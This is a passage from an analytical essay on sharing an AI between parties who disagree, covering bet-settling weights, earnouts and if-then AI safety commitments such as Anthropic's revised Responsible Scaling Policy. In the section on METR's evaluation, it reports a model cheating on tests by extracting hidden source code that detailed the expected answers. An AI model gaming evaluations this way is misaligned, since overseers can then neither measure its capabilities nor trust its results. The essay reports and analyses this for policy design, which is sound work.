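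The general formula uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far a party's probabilities are from the true ones. It is the sum, over all possible observations, of the true probability times the natural logarithm of the true probability divided by the party's. A party whose probabilities are exactly right has a divergence of zero. With each observation, the logarithm of the weight ratio grows on average by the difference between the two parties' divergences. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) derives the same formula for the wealth of investors who bet repeatedly against each other.

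| True probability of a rise | West's probability | East's probability | Average growth per reading | Typical odds for West after 100 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.081 | 3,300 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.005 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 0.52 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.016 | 5 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 to 1 |

A party loses influence much more slowly when its errors are small. East's error in the second row is a quarter of its error in the first, and the weights move about one-sixteenth as fast.

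Luck also matters a lot. In the first row, anything from 55 to 65 rises would be unremarkable, but the odds would be 58 to 1 with 55 rises and about 190,000 to 1 with 65. In the last row, the towns are equally wrong, yet more than a third of the time one of them will be ahead by at least 58 to 1 after 100 readings.

Neither town learns anything from the readings. Suppose East instead thought there was a 10% chance that West's figure was right. East's probability for any series of readings would then be at least a tenth of West's, so West could never get more than ten times East's weight. If East's own figure turned out to be right, allowing for West's would reduce East's relative weight by at most a tenth. Easley and colleagues show that the same holds for investors. A Bayesian who considers a finite list of models that includes the true one never falls far behind someone who knows the truth,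 but one whose list omits the true model eventually loses everything to a competitor who learns it. How much a party can lose therefore depends less on its initial forecast than on whether it allowed for being wrong.

### What happens to traders who forecast badly

In the 1950s the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that competition drives out firms that don't act as if they maximised profit. Others argued that markets also drive out investors with poor forecasts, an idea known as the market selection hypothesis. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved a version of it. If some traders have correct beliefs and all traders are equally patient, only those with correct beliefs survive in the long run.

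Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to every Pareto-optimal way of dividing up goods, whether or not a market produced it, which makes it directly relevant to a shared AI. Their later survey, *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), explains the mechanism. Suppose West is certain that the share of rises in an endless series of readings will settle at 0.6, and East is certain that it will settle at 0.4. Each would trade away everything it owned in the futures it considers impossible for more in the futures it expects, so whichever is wrong ends up with nothing. Attitudes to risk make no difference to who survives.

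Inaccurate traders can also survive if everyone is wrong, in which case the least wrong trader wins, or if they are patient enough to make up for their errors. On the table's logarithmic scale, a trader who discounts the future by 1% per period gains 0.041 per period over one who discounts it by 5%. That would more than offset the error in the second row but not the one in the first.

Markets may also not allow every bet. Blume and Easley describe such a market, where optimists push the price of an asset so high that better-informed traders prefer to spend their money now, save too little, and lose wealth to the optimists. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, studied traders whose dislike of risk is separate from their willingness to shift spending over time, and found that less accurate traders coexist with more accurate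 ones or even displace them in a broad range of plausible settings. Dindo (2017), in *Survival in Speculative Markets*, concluded that the market selection hypothesis generally fails, even when traders can bet on everything.

Most of these exceptions do little to help a party to a shared AI, because Critch's parties maximise expected utility and his AI settles every bet on its observations that both would accept. A stubborn party is therefore less likely to keep its influence over such an AI than a stubborn trader is to keep money in a real market.

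### The case for the shift

Both parties wanted the shift, which raised each party's expected payoff from 20 to 27 in the cake example. Critch and Russell (2017) point out in *Servant of Many Masters* that people are more likely to give up separate AI systems for a shared one if the shared one is attractive.

There is also a case for letting the more accurate party gain influence. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) consider two traders and two possible events. One trader gives the first event a probability of 0.6, and the other gives it 0.4. If they are free to bet, each consumes 60% of the goods if the event they thought more likely happens and 40% otherwise. Forcing them to split the goods equally is better for both only if the first event's true probability is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Outside that range, the more accurate trader would have done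 better with the bet. An outsider who imposes fixed weights therefore can't assume that this benefits both parties.

But the same paper contains a strong argument against relying on the parties' agreement. Blume and colleagues prove that if two people disagree about the probability of any course of events, and an arrangement that is Pareto-optimal by their own beliefs leaves something for both, then no single true set of probabilities would make that arrangement Pareto-optimal. If red really had a probability of 0.9, for example, the bet on the cake's colour would be worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob. A robot that ignored the colour, gave Alice the whole cake 85% of the time and split it otherwise would be worth 28.5 to Alice and still 3 to Bob. Whatever the true probability is, some other arrangement would be better for at least one of them and worse for neither, but nobody can identify it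 without knowing that probability.

The shift rewards accuracy only in a limited sense, because the AI scores the beliefs that the parties held when they signed. This gives them a reason to investigate before signing but none afterwards. As Bob's private test of the camera showed, they may then keep what they learn to themselves.

### Small forecasts and large stakes

The AI treats all its observations alike when it adjusts the weights, so a party can gain control of rare, serious decisions by being good at predicting frequent, trivial observations. Suppose West is better at predicting the hourly readings, and after 100 of them its weight is 3,300 times East's. East is better at judging the dam upstream, to which it gives a 1% chance of failing each year, while West gives it 0.1%. If the dam fails, East's weight rises tenfold relative to West's, but West's is still 330 times as large. East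 then has almost no say in the response to the only event that mattered to either town, even though it judged the risk better.

Defenders of the shift can reply that East accepted this when it signed. But East did so because it expected to win on the hourly readings too, so its consent is weak evidence that those readings should decide who handles a dam failure.

The towns could agree that only certain observations, such as floods and dam inspections, change the weights. The AI would still use the hourly readings to forecast the river. But evidence from rare events accumulates slowly. Fifty years without a dam failure would improve West's odds by a factor of only 1.6, so the weights would hardly change in a lifetime.

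This repair rules out every bet on the excluded observations, which is a loss by the parties' own beliefs. In the cake example, excluding the colour would remove the whole gain. However, Blume and colleagues show that an arrangement can be optimal under true beliefs only if nobody's share depends on events that leave everyone's resources unchanged. Judged by true beliefs, then, the parties lose nothing of value.

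### Events that a party ruled out

A party that gave zero probability to something that happens loses all its weight at once, like the party in the frozen-lake experiment that thought the robot could never slip. Worse, Critch and Russell's proof implies that if an event occurs that every party considered impossible, all the weights are zero and any action satisfies the condition for Pareto optimality, so the theorem gives the AI no guidance.

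The simplest fix is to require every party to give each possible observation a probability of at least, say, 1%. No single observation could then change the odds by more than a factor of 100. But a party that is rightly certain would lose 1% of its relative weight with every observation, or about 63% over 100 observations.

Another repair is to set a floor on each party's weight. With weights of 3,300 to 1 in West's favor, the AI would impose a loss of 3,000 on East to gain 1 for West. If no town's weight could fall below 0.1, the AI would never impose a loss on East of more than nine times West's gain. In the cake example, neither party loses anything from a floor below one-third, because the robot still gives the whole cake to the better predictor. A floor above one-third makes it split the cake every time, which leaves each party 7 worse off. A low floor therefore still lets Bob lose an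 ordinary bet, but it prevents the AI from giving his interests almost no weight.

Easley and colleagues propose a gentler method for an investor weighing several hypotheses, which could also be applied to parties. After the *t*-th update, the investor adds 1/t² to every weight and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose the river's true rate of rises is 0.6 for 10,000 readings and then changes to 0.4, East's figure. East would need about another 10,000 readings to catch up without the additions, but at most about 230 with them. If the rate never changes, the investor's total loss from using this method stays below a fixed limit, however long the process continues. The towns' ex ante loss would also be small, because such small additions change what the AI does only when the stakes are extremely lopsided.

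### When the loser wants to leave

Critch and Russell say that agreements of this kind could make negotiations more successful, provided the parties are still willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. Whether the loser wants to leave depends partly on what it has learnt. Blume and colleagues simulated a trader who gave an event a probability of 0.55 when the truth was 0.5. Over 100 periods its wealth fell, on average, by about three years' income, and its welfare fell as much as if it had permanently lost roughly 6% of its consumption. The trader still blamed bad luck and expected to own everything eventually. A loser may therefore stay in the agreement if it keeps its original beliefs, but it has good reason to leave if it changes its mind about the disputed facts.

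If the parties can bind themselves, for instance by each depositing money that they forfeit if they leave, they lose nothing ex ante. But a country is much harder to bind than a person, especially if it could cut the AI's power.

The alternative is to guarantee the loser at least as much as it could get by leaving. Suppose either party could walk out after seeing the cake and get something worth 5. The robot would then have to split the cake a quarter of the time and give it all to the winner otherwise. The loser would get 5 on average and the winner 27.5, so each party would value the plan at 0.9 × 27.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 25.25 beforehand. That is slightly less than the 27 each would expect without the guarantee, but neither party could expect to do better by leaving after seeing the cake.

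Slowing the shift is less useful. If the AI took the square root of each change in the odds, West would lead by only 58 to 1 after 100 readings, but by 3,300 to 1 after 200. Blume and colleagues draw a similar distinction in financial markets between transaction costs, which slow a trader's loss of wealth, and borrowing limits, which cap the total loss.

### Who controls what the AI observes

In Critch's model, only the AI acts once it starts work. Real parties go on acting, and Critch and Russell leave this to future work. Suppose West had given a high reading on some gauge a probability of 0.9 and East had given it 0.5. If West can secretly make the gauge read high, each high reading multiplies West's weight relative to East's by 1.8, and ten of them multiply it by more than 350. A party could also press for more measurements of the kind it predicts well.

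West benefits from this because it is secret. If East knew that West controlled the gauge, it would also predict a high reading, and the weights would hardly change. The towns could therefore agree in advance on a list of instruments and a timetable, and count only readings that neither town can influence. But they would again give up the bets on everything else, and the better-placed town might lose its most valuable source of evidence.

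### Using the better forecast for everyone

None of these repairs deals with the most basic objection, that being good at predicting rivers doesn't entitle a town to have its interests served. The reply is that the better predictor is entitled to the stakes because it won a bet the loser agreed to, not because it was skilled. This is convincing when two people bet over a cake, but much less so when a council has staked its residents' safety.

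An AI can also learn from the better predictor without giving that party's interests more weight. It could start with a pooled belief that assigns West's and East's models a probability of one-half each, and keep the weights on the two towns' interests equal and fixed. After 100 readings, the odds would favor West's model by 3,300 to 1, so the AI would forecast the river almost exactly as West does. It would still count a flood on the east bank as heavily as it did on the first day.

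Pooling can also be more accurate. In the third row of the table, where the true probability is 0.52, the weights eventually favour West, whose figure is 0.6. A simple average of the two figures would have been much closer, at 0.5. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes this point about markets, where selecting the most accurate trader loses the accuracy gained by balancing opposite biases. The pool described above has the same fault because it converges on one model. An AI that also considered mixtures of the two models would avoid it.

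Fixed weights with a pooled belief give up the most ex ante, with Alice and Bob losing 7 each and the towns 4 each. That loss seems too large for parties who risk only what is theirs, and shifting weights with a floor would be a better choice for them. Fixed weights are easier to defend for governments, or anyone else acting on behalf of people who didn't sign, since no one then bears the harm because their representatives misjudged the river. But a government that is sure of its forecasts may value the shared AI so much less without the bet that it builds its own.

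## How can differing beliefs make an agreement possible?

Critch's AI settles the parties' bets by giving more weight to whoever predicted its observations better. Parties can instead write a bet into an ordinary contract, which leaves the AI's priorities unchanged. The terms of such a *contingent agreement* depend on an event to which the parties assign different probabilities, and sometimes it is the only deal that both would sign.

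Suppose a developer would gain 5 from deploying an AI system in a town, and the town would lose 100 if the system failed. The developer puts the chance of failure at 0.01, and the town puts it at 0.10. Both judge a deal by its expected value in money. The town expects to lose 10, so it wants a payment of more than 10 to agree. The developer would lose money by paying more than 5, so no fixed payment satisfies both.

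Now suppose the developer promises to pay an amount K only if the system fails. By its own estimate, this promise has an expected cost of 0.01 × K, so it still expects to profit if K is below 500. The town expects to receive 0.10 × K, which more than covers its expected loss if K is above 100. Both therefore expect to gain from any K between 100 and 500.

| Terms | Worth to the developer | Worth to the town |
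|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment of 7.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 100 on failure | 4 | 0 |
| 200 on failure | 3 | 10 |
| 500 on failure | 0 | 40 |
| 80 on failure, 3 up front | 1.2 | 1 |

Each unit of compensation costs the developer 0.01 and is worth 0.10 to the town. Each unit promised therefore narrows the gap of 5 between what the town needs and what the developer gains by 0.09, and closing the gap takes about 56 units. In the last row, the developer can pay at most 80. Its promise covers 8 of the town's expected loss of 10, so the town needs more than 2 up front. The promise costs the developer 0.8, so it can offer up to 4.2. If the developer could pay only 50, no deal would be possible, because the town would want more than 5 up front and the developer would offer less than 4.5.

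### How a group shares a gamble

In *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968), the economist Robert Wilson studied groups, or *syndicates*, that must make one decision under uncertainty and share the payoff. Members may hold different beliefs and tolerate different amounts of risk. Wilson asked when such a group could act as though it were one person with one belief and one utility function. He had already found explicit formulas for a special case in *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (1967).

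*Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1981) gives an example in which two people share a payoff x that depends on a state s between 0 and 1. The first thinks all values of s are equally likely. The second thinks higher values are likelier, with a probability density of 2s. Both have logarithmic utility, so doubling a person's share is always worth the same to them. One Pareto-optimal rule gives the first person x ÷ (1 + 2s) and the second the rest. If s is 0.25, the first person gets two-thirds of the payoff, and if s is 0.75, the second gets 60%. Each person gets the larger share in the states they think likelier than the other person does, just as the compensation deal moves money to the town in the state that worries it.

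When this pair choose between investments, they behave like one person whose belief is the average of theirs. This doesn't contradict Mongin's theorem, because the average belief applies only to ranking investments by their total payoff in each state. The sharing rule, which uses each person's own belief, then determines how that payoff is split.

Even this limited kind of group belief doesn't always exist. If the second person's utility is the square root of their share, no single belief and utility describe the pair's choices. Wilson's theorem was that members with different beliefs can act as one person exactly when, in every state, each member's share is a linear function of the total. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, corrected this by showing that linear shares are sufficient but not necessary. Their earlier draft adds a third member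 to the logarithmic pair, with square-root utility and the pair's average belief. The three can act as one person even though the third member's fraction of the payoff grows with the total. But the second and third members couldn't have acted as one person without the first. If they had formed a group beforehand, the first would have had to learn about each of them separately before joining. Parties who join an AI agreement one at a time may face the same problem.

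### What the payment does for each side

Howard Raiffa, and later David Lax and James Sebenius, brought this way of thinking into advice for negotiators, who often treat a difference in forecasts as an obstacle. Such a difference can help a buyer and seller agree on the sale of a company. They can use an *earnout*, which makes part of the price depend on how the company performs after the sale. The seller gives up some certain cash for the chance of more later, as Business Law Today's *The Ins and Outs of Earn-Outs* (2022) explains.

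When the drug company Sanofi bought Genzyme in 2011, Genzyme's managers believed they had fixed problems at their factories, and they had high hopes for a new drug, Lemtrada. Sanofi was less optimistic. It paid $74 a share in cash and promised up to $14 more: $1 if the factories met production targets for two existing drugs, $1 if the US regulator approved Lemtrada, and $12 in steps if its sales rose from $400 million to $2.8 billion. Sanofi didn't need to accept Genzyme's forecasts, because it would pay extra only if they came true.

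Quinn (2013), in *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth Is*, tested the rival explanation that sellers accept earnouts to signal something good they know about their own company. If so, buyers should have raised their estimates of the payments after taking over. Instead, the average estimate fell from 70% of the maximum to just under 55% over the first eight quarters. Quinn concluded that earnouts mainly deal with uncertainty that both sides share. The fall could also reflect how buyers ran the companies, but it counts against the idea that sellers usually knew something favourable.

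Contingent payments can be useful even when nobody disagrees about the facts. Suppose the developer and the town both put the chance of failure at 0.01, but a loss of 100 would bankrupt the town, so it would rather lose 6 for certain than take that chance. A fixed payment would have to exceed 6, which is more than the developer gains. A promise to pay 100 on failure costs the developer only 1 on average and removes the town's risk. This deal shares risk without either side betting against the other's forecast.

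The payment also tests whether the developer believes its own figure. A developer that claims a 1% chance of failure but privately expects 6% would expect to lose money by promising 100 on failure, paying 6 on average to gain 5. If it agrees to pay 80 on failure and 3 up front for the same gain, it must think the chance is below 2.5%. Program on Negotiation's *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen* applies the idea to a builder who promises to finish in two months. The homeowner, following advice from the negotiation scholar Lawrence Susskind, offers a 5% bonus for finishing on time and asks for a 5% penalty for delay. The claim that a truthful builder should be happy to accept seems too strong, since one with little money in the bank might still refuse the penalty, so an acceptance reveals more about the builder's beliefs than a refusal does.

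Finally, the developer has a reason to prevent failure. Suppose extra monitoring costs 0.5 and the developer believes it would cut the chance of failure from 0.01 to 0.002. If the developer has made a fixed payment, it gains nothing from the monitoring. If it instead owes 80 on failure, it expects the monitoring to save it 0.64, so the monitoring is worthwhile. But this incentive depends on the developer's own belief, so it is too weak if the town is right. If monitoring would actually cut the chance from 0.10 to 0.02, it would save an expected 6.4, but the developer still wouldn't spend more than 0.64 on it.

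### Do negotiators find such deals, and do the deals last?

Confidence alone can prevent agreement. In *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021) gave people an easy or a hard task to change how highly they rated their own performance. Pairs then bargained over a sum that depended on how well they had done. Bargaining failed more than three times as often after the easy task. When a gap in expectations prevents agreement in this way, a contingent deal is one possible remedy.

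People don't always think of making a contingent agreement. In *It's a Bet!*, Kray, Lind and Thompson (2005) varied how much negotiators cared about their relationship with the other side and how accountable they were for the result. People negotiated in one experiment and responded to a scenario in the other. When one concern outweighed the other, negotiators were less likely to look for ways to use their differences and construct a contingent agreement. An official who must defend every concession at home and has no relationship with the other side seems unlikely to find such a deal, though neither experiment involved governments.

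Company sales provide much more evidence. SRS Acquiom's *M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* (2026) reports earnouts in 24% of the 2025 sales of private companies it studied outside the life sciences, up from 17% between 2014 and 2022. The figure was 78% in biotechnology and pharmaceuticals. Finance consultant Rahul Chhabra's CLS Blue Sky Blog post *M&A Earnouts, Risk Allocation, and Post-Closing Incentive Conflicts* (2026) reports that the median earnout in 2025 was 39% of the deal in sales below $10 million and about 20% in those above $500 million.

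Sellers usually receive much less than the maximum earnout. SRS Acquiom's *M&A Undisclosed Liability Claims and Earnout Achievement* (2025) examined 100 deals outside the life sciences that had closed since 2021, with combined earnouts of up to $3.6 billion. Buyers had paid something in 59% of the deals, but 21% of the $3.6 billion. In life sciences deals, buyers had paid 19% of the money that had come due.

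These figures don't mean that the agreements were mistakes. Someone who sold at $74 a share and missed the extra $14 may still have preferred that to no sale, and sellers don't expect to receive the maximum. But sellers accept earnouts partly because they are more optimistic than buyers, so the low payments suggest that the buyers were often closer to the truth. Buyers could instead have held performance down once they were in charge. The totals don't show which explanation is right.

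The deals don't reliably end the argument either. Susskind lists avoiding lawsuits among the advantages of contingent contracts. But Kip Wallen of SRS Acquiom, which represents sellers after deals close, told S&P Global in *Private equity gambles on earnouts to close exit deals* (2025) that disputes over earnouts are common and full payment is rare. A lawyer quoted in the same article said that earnouts can delay disputes over a company's value but rarely resolve them. Both see many disputes in their work, but their account fits the low payments. Susskind's claim is more plausible for a building deadline than for a company's profits, because it's easier to check whether the builder has finished.

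### Proving that the event happened

A contingent agreement is only useful if the parties can later agree on whether the event occurred. Suppose the developer and the town both expect to be able to prove only 60% of failures. The promise of 80 is then worth 4.8 to the town, so it wants more than 5.2 up front. The developer would offer at most 4.52, so they can't reach a deal.

Even a measurable event can be open to interpretation. Chhabra describes how a buyer can lower a company's reported earnings without breaking accounting rules, by moving expenses into the earnout period, delaying the recording of revenue or charging the company for a share of head-office costs. A seller who still manages the company is tempted to raise earnings instead, and may chase short-term targets.

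The milestone may also become impossible to reach as the contract describes it. Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, and agreed to pay up to $2.35 billion more if Auris reached regulatory and commercial milestones. The contract relied on a simplified approval route for devices that resemble existing ones. That route became unavailable, and the sellers complained that Johnson & Johnson hadn't pursued another. A Delaware court awarded them more than $1 billion. In January 2026, the state's Supreme Court partly reversed the decision, holding that courts couldn't use the general duty of good faith to add protections that the parties had failed to negotiate. An agreement about an AI system's test results would need to specify what happens if the test becomes obsolete.

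### Who can influence the event

In an earnout, the buyer controls the company and saves money if the company misses its targets, while the seller bears the loss. The compensation deal creates a better incentive, because the developer controls the system and can avoid paying by preventing a failure. But the developer could also hide a failure, so someone else should decide whether one has occurred.

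The town's incentives can also be a problem. If it receives 200 after losing 100, it is 100 better off when the system fails, so a town that runs the backup pumps would have little reason to maintain them. If it receives 80 instead, it still loses 20 when the system fails, so both sides want the system to work.

Sometimes a fixed fee is better than a royalty. *Financial Risk and the Burdens of Contracts* describes a company that wanted an artist to design a product and offered her a royalty on each set sold. To persuade her to invest a lot of time, the company should have shown that it expected high sales, but its offer suggested that it feared low ones. They settled on an attractive fixed fee, which put the risk on the company because it chose how hard to market the product. However, the fixed fee gave the artist no direct financial reason to make the designs exceptional.

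### What the other side may know

The artist's suspicion applies to any contingent deal, because an eager partner may have seen evidence that you haven't. Geanakoplos and Sebenius (1982), in *Don't Bet on It*, showed, much as Milgrom and Stokey did, that two parties who share a prior can talk each other out of any bet. Parties with different priors may still bet. But Morris, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, showed that when both sides also have private information, each will bet for or against an event at good enough odds but will refuse to bet at odds in between. Small differences in belief may therefore produce no deal.

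How worried the town should be depends on the terms. If the developer pays it 3 up front and 80 if the system fails, the town's expected gain is 3 − 20p, where p is the chance of failure. The town gains whenever p is below 0.15, and the deal is even better for it if the developer secretly knows that the system is very safe. If the developer secretly knew that the system was dangerous, the developer would lose money by offering these terms.

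Now suppose the developer offers 500 on failure but asks the town to pay 20 up front. The town expects to gain 0.10 × 400 − 20 = 20. If the developer's estimate of 0.01 is right, the town loses 16 on average. The developer's confidence should make the town hesitate, because the town would be betting against someone who knows the system better.

### Promises the developer can't keep

The town is protected against a dishonest developer only if the developer can pay. A failure serious enough to trigger the payment might also bankrupt the company. A developer that expects this loses nothing by promising 80, or 500, so its promise no longer shows that it thinks the system is safe. If the town thought there was only an even chance of being paid, it would value the 80 at 4 and want more than 6 up front, but a developer that expected to pay in full would offer less than 4.2.

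In company sales, buyers typically keep the earnout money until it is due, according to King & Spalding's *Problems with M&A Earnouts*. The alternative is escrow, in which a neutral third party holds the money. Escrow would solve the town's problem but could make the deal too expensive. With a payment of 80 on failure, the two sides together expect to gain only 2.2. If tying up 80 for a year costs the developer 3%, or 2.4, that is more than the expected gain, and no upfront payment would satisfy both.

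### Compensation or gambling

The parties' combined expected gain is 0.09 × K − 5, which grows as K rises, so two parties who didn't mind risk would raise K beyond compensation until the developer could promise no more. The part of K above 100 covers no loss and is a bet on whether the system will fail.

The parties can avoid this by limiting the payment to the loss. Suppose the developer can afford to pay 100 on failure and adds 2 up front. The town is then 2 better off whatever happens, and the developer also expects to gain 2. This deal would suit both sides even if the town came to accept the developer's estimate of 0.01 for the probability of failure.

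That result depends on the assumption that 100 in money makes up for the damage. Money may make up for a flooded warehouse, but it can't make up for deaths, and a payment to the council may never reach the families who lost their homes. In such cases the promise would still show the developer's confidence and give it a reason to take care, but no value of K would make up for the residents' loss.

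## What would a contingent agreement on AI policy need in order to work?

The developer's deal with the town made a payment depend on an event, but an agreement about AI policy can make an action depend on one. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives an early account of this idea, which he helped develop in 2023. In an *if-then commitment*, an AI developer agrees that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that it will delay releasing or developing the model until they are.

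Karnofsky's main example is a model that could coach someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no real expertise, through making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, with a chance of success above, say, 10%. The developer of such a model would have to make sure that determined users couldn't get this advice from it, and make terrorists very unlikely to steal the *model weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model.

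He thought this could appeal both to people who expect such capabilities soon and to people who expect them late or never. The first group would expect important safeguards before long, and the second would expect to do little more than run tests. Suppose a government wants restrictions now that would cost a developer 20. The developer puts the chance that its models will reach the capability within five years at 0.05, and the government puts it at 0.6. If the developer signs an if-then commitment instead, it pays 1 for testing and loses 100 if it has to stop and build safeguards. It expects to lose 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6, so it would rather sign than accept the restrictions. The government gets safeguards if the models reach the capability, which it considers likely.

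In the flood gates example, each town wanted the AI only because it expected the other to be flooded. A developer and a government, by contrast, can agree about what should happen whether or not the capability appears, and disagree only about whether it will. But they agree about what should happen only if the developer thinks the safeguards would be right. If it signed because it expected never to have to apply them, it will want to leave the agreement as soon as it has to.

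An if-then commitment also doesn't help when people disagree about harm rather than capability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the two camps expected similar capabilities by 2100 but disagreed about the consequences. A developer that gives the capability a probability of 0.9 but thinks it harmless would expect to lose 91 from the commitment, and would prefer the restrictions.

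### What the parties have to settle

| Part | Question for the parties | Karnofsky's weapons example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which finding sets off the obligation? | A model can coach a novice to a substantial chance of success |
| Measuring body | Who looks for it, and how? | The developer's own testers, and in time outside auditors |
| Consequence | What must the developer then do? | Block the advice and protect the weights, or neither release nor store the model |
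| Deadline | By when, and what if there is no answer in time? | Before release, and sooner if tests suggest that the capability is near |
| Enforcement | What does a breach cost, and who imposes the cost? | Scrutiny by the board and auditors, and later regulation |
| Exit | When may a party stop complying? | When a developer outside the commitment is close to building more capable models |

An unreliable trigger can prevent a deal. Suppose the test gives a false alarm for one in five models that lack the capability. The developer now puts the chance of having to stop at 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24, so it expects to lose 25 and won't sign. If the test instead misses half the dangerous models, the government's chance of getting safeguards falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

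Testing the capability directly would mean asking novices to build and release a weapon with the model's help, which nobody can do, so developers mostly rely on easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these is probably safe, but one that passes may still be unable to coach anyone through building a weapon. Karnofsky recommended a buffer, with the obligation beginning when tests show that the capability is near. This protects the government against missing a dangerous model, but it also causes more false alarms, which burden the party that thinks the danger is remote.

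### One test, three results

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, judged by how long skilled people need, that it completes half the time. METR found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts. Suppose two parties had agreed on extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, one working week:

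| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Trigger at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Not reached |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Reached |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | | Reached |

Each party could argue for the result it preferred. One could say that a model that steals the answer hasn't done the task, and the other that stealing it takes skill and that a model causing harm in the real world wouldn't be following the rules of a test. The standard method is also awkward for a trigger because it counts cheating as failure, so a model that cheats more looks less dangerous. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure put GPT-5.6 roughly level with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

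METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI. That judgment may well have been right, but it would be no use for settling a contingent agreement. The parties need a test because they disagree about the trend, so a measuring body that relies on the trend has to take one party's side.

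The parties could choose the scoring method when they sign. They could also agree to use the upper end of the confidence interval, which would bring even the lowest reading to the threshold, or to require a better test before release whenever the readings differ widely. The last two rules both count uncertainty against the developer. I expect a developer that is confident in its forecast to accept the test requirement more readily, because it can end the delay by helping to build the better test.

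The measuring body also has to be free to report what it finds. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A contingent agreement must at least give the measuring body the right to publish whether the model has reached the trigger, which wouldn't reveal trade secrets.

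### Anthropic rewrites its pledge

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the first sets of if-then commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

It was hard to tell whether the triggers had been met. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models began passing most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but found that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

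Anthropic's trigger for automated AI research had a similar problem. In February 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached this threshold, but Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A rewritten policy, which took effect later that month, introduced a new threshold that a model would cross if it could "compress" two years of AI progress into one. This could have meant doubling the speed at which AI improves or doubling the productivity of researchers, and a company short of computing power might double its researchers' productivity without doubling its progress. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the speed of improvement.

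The rewrite also changed the commitment itself. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 24 February, whether the company must delay a highly capable model depends on its competitors:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
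- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Neither promise applies if a close competitor has weak safeguards, or good ones that Anthropic can't verify, as one would expect in a race. The promise to match careful competitors also becomes harder to trigger as the number of competitors grows. If each independently has an 80% chance of providing strong enough evidence, the chance that all do is 51% with three competitors and 33% with five.

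Anthropic's reason is that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who made the same point to TIME about making unilateral commitments while "competitors are blazing ahead". This is a serious argument, and Karnofsky had suggested an escape clause in 2024 to deal with it. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen, so an escape clause would have kept the original promise in force until it did.

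Anthropic could instead have kept the promise and defined the later safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply. It considered this but rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy. An open change is better because outsiders at least know what they can't rely on.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. Karnofsky, giving his personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. A LessWrong commenter on the post recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some observers now give no weight to any such promise by an AI company.

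Both accounts can be true, because the policy was not an agreement between two parties. Anthropic's board can approve changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and nobody who relied on the original promise has a vote. Under a contract, the developer would have needed the other party's consent to change the terms, and that party could have asked for something in return.

### OpenAI reaches its threshold

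OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) allowed further development only of models whose risk, after safeguards, was "high" or lower. A model could rank as "critical" in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) made this threshold easier to reach, requiring such flaws only in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also made the condition for continuing development easier to meet. The company promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

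In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to apply this to a model called Astra:

| Date | OpenAI's assessment of Astra | OpenAI's actions |
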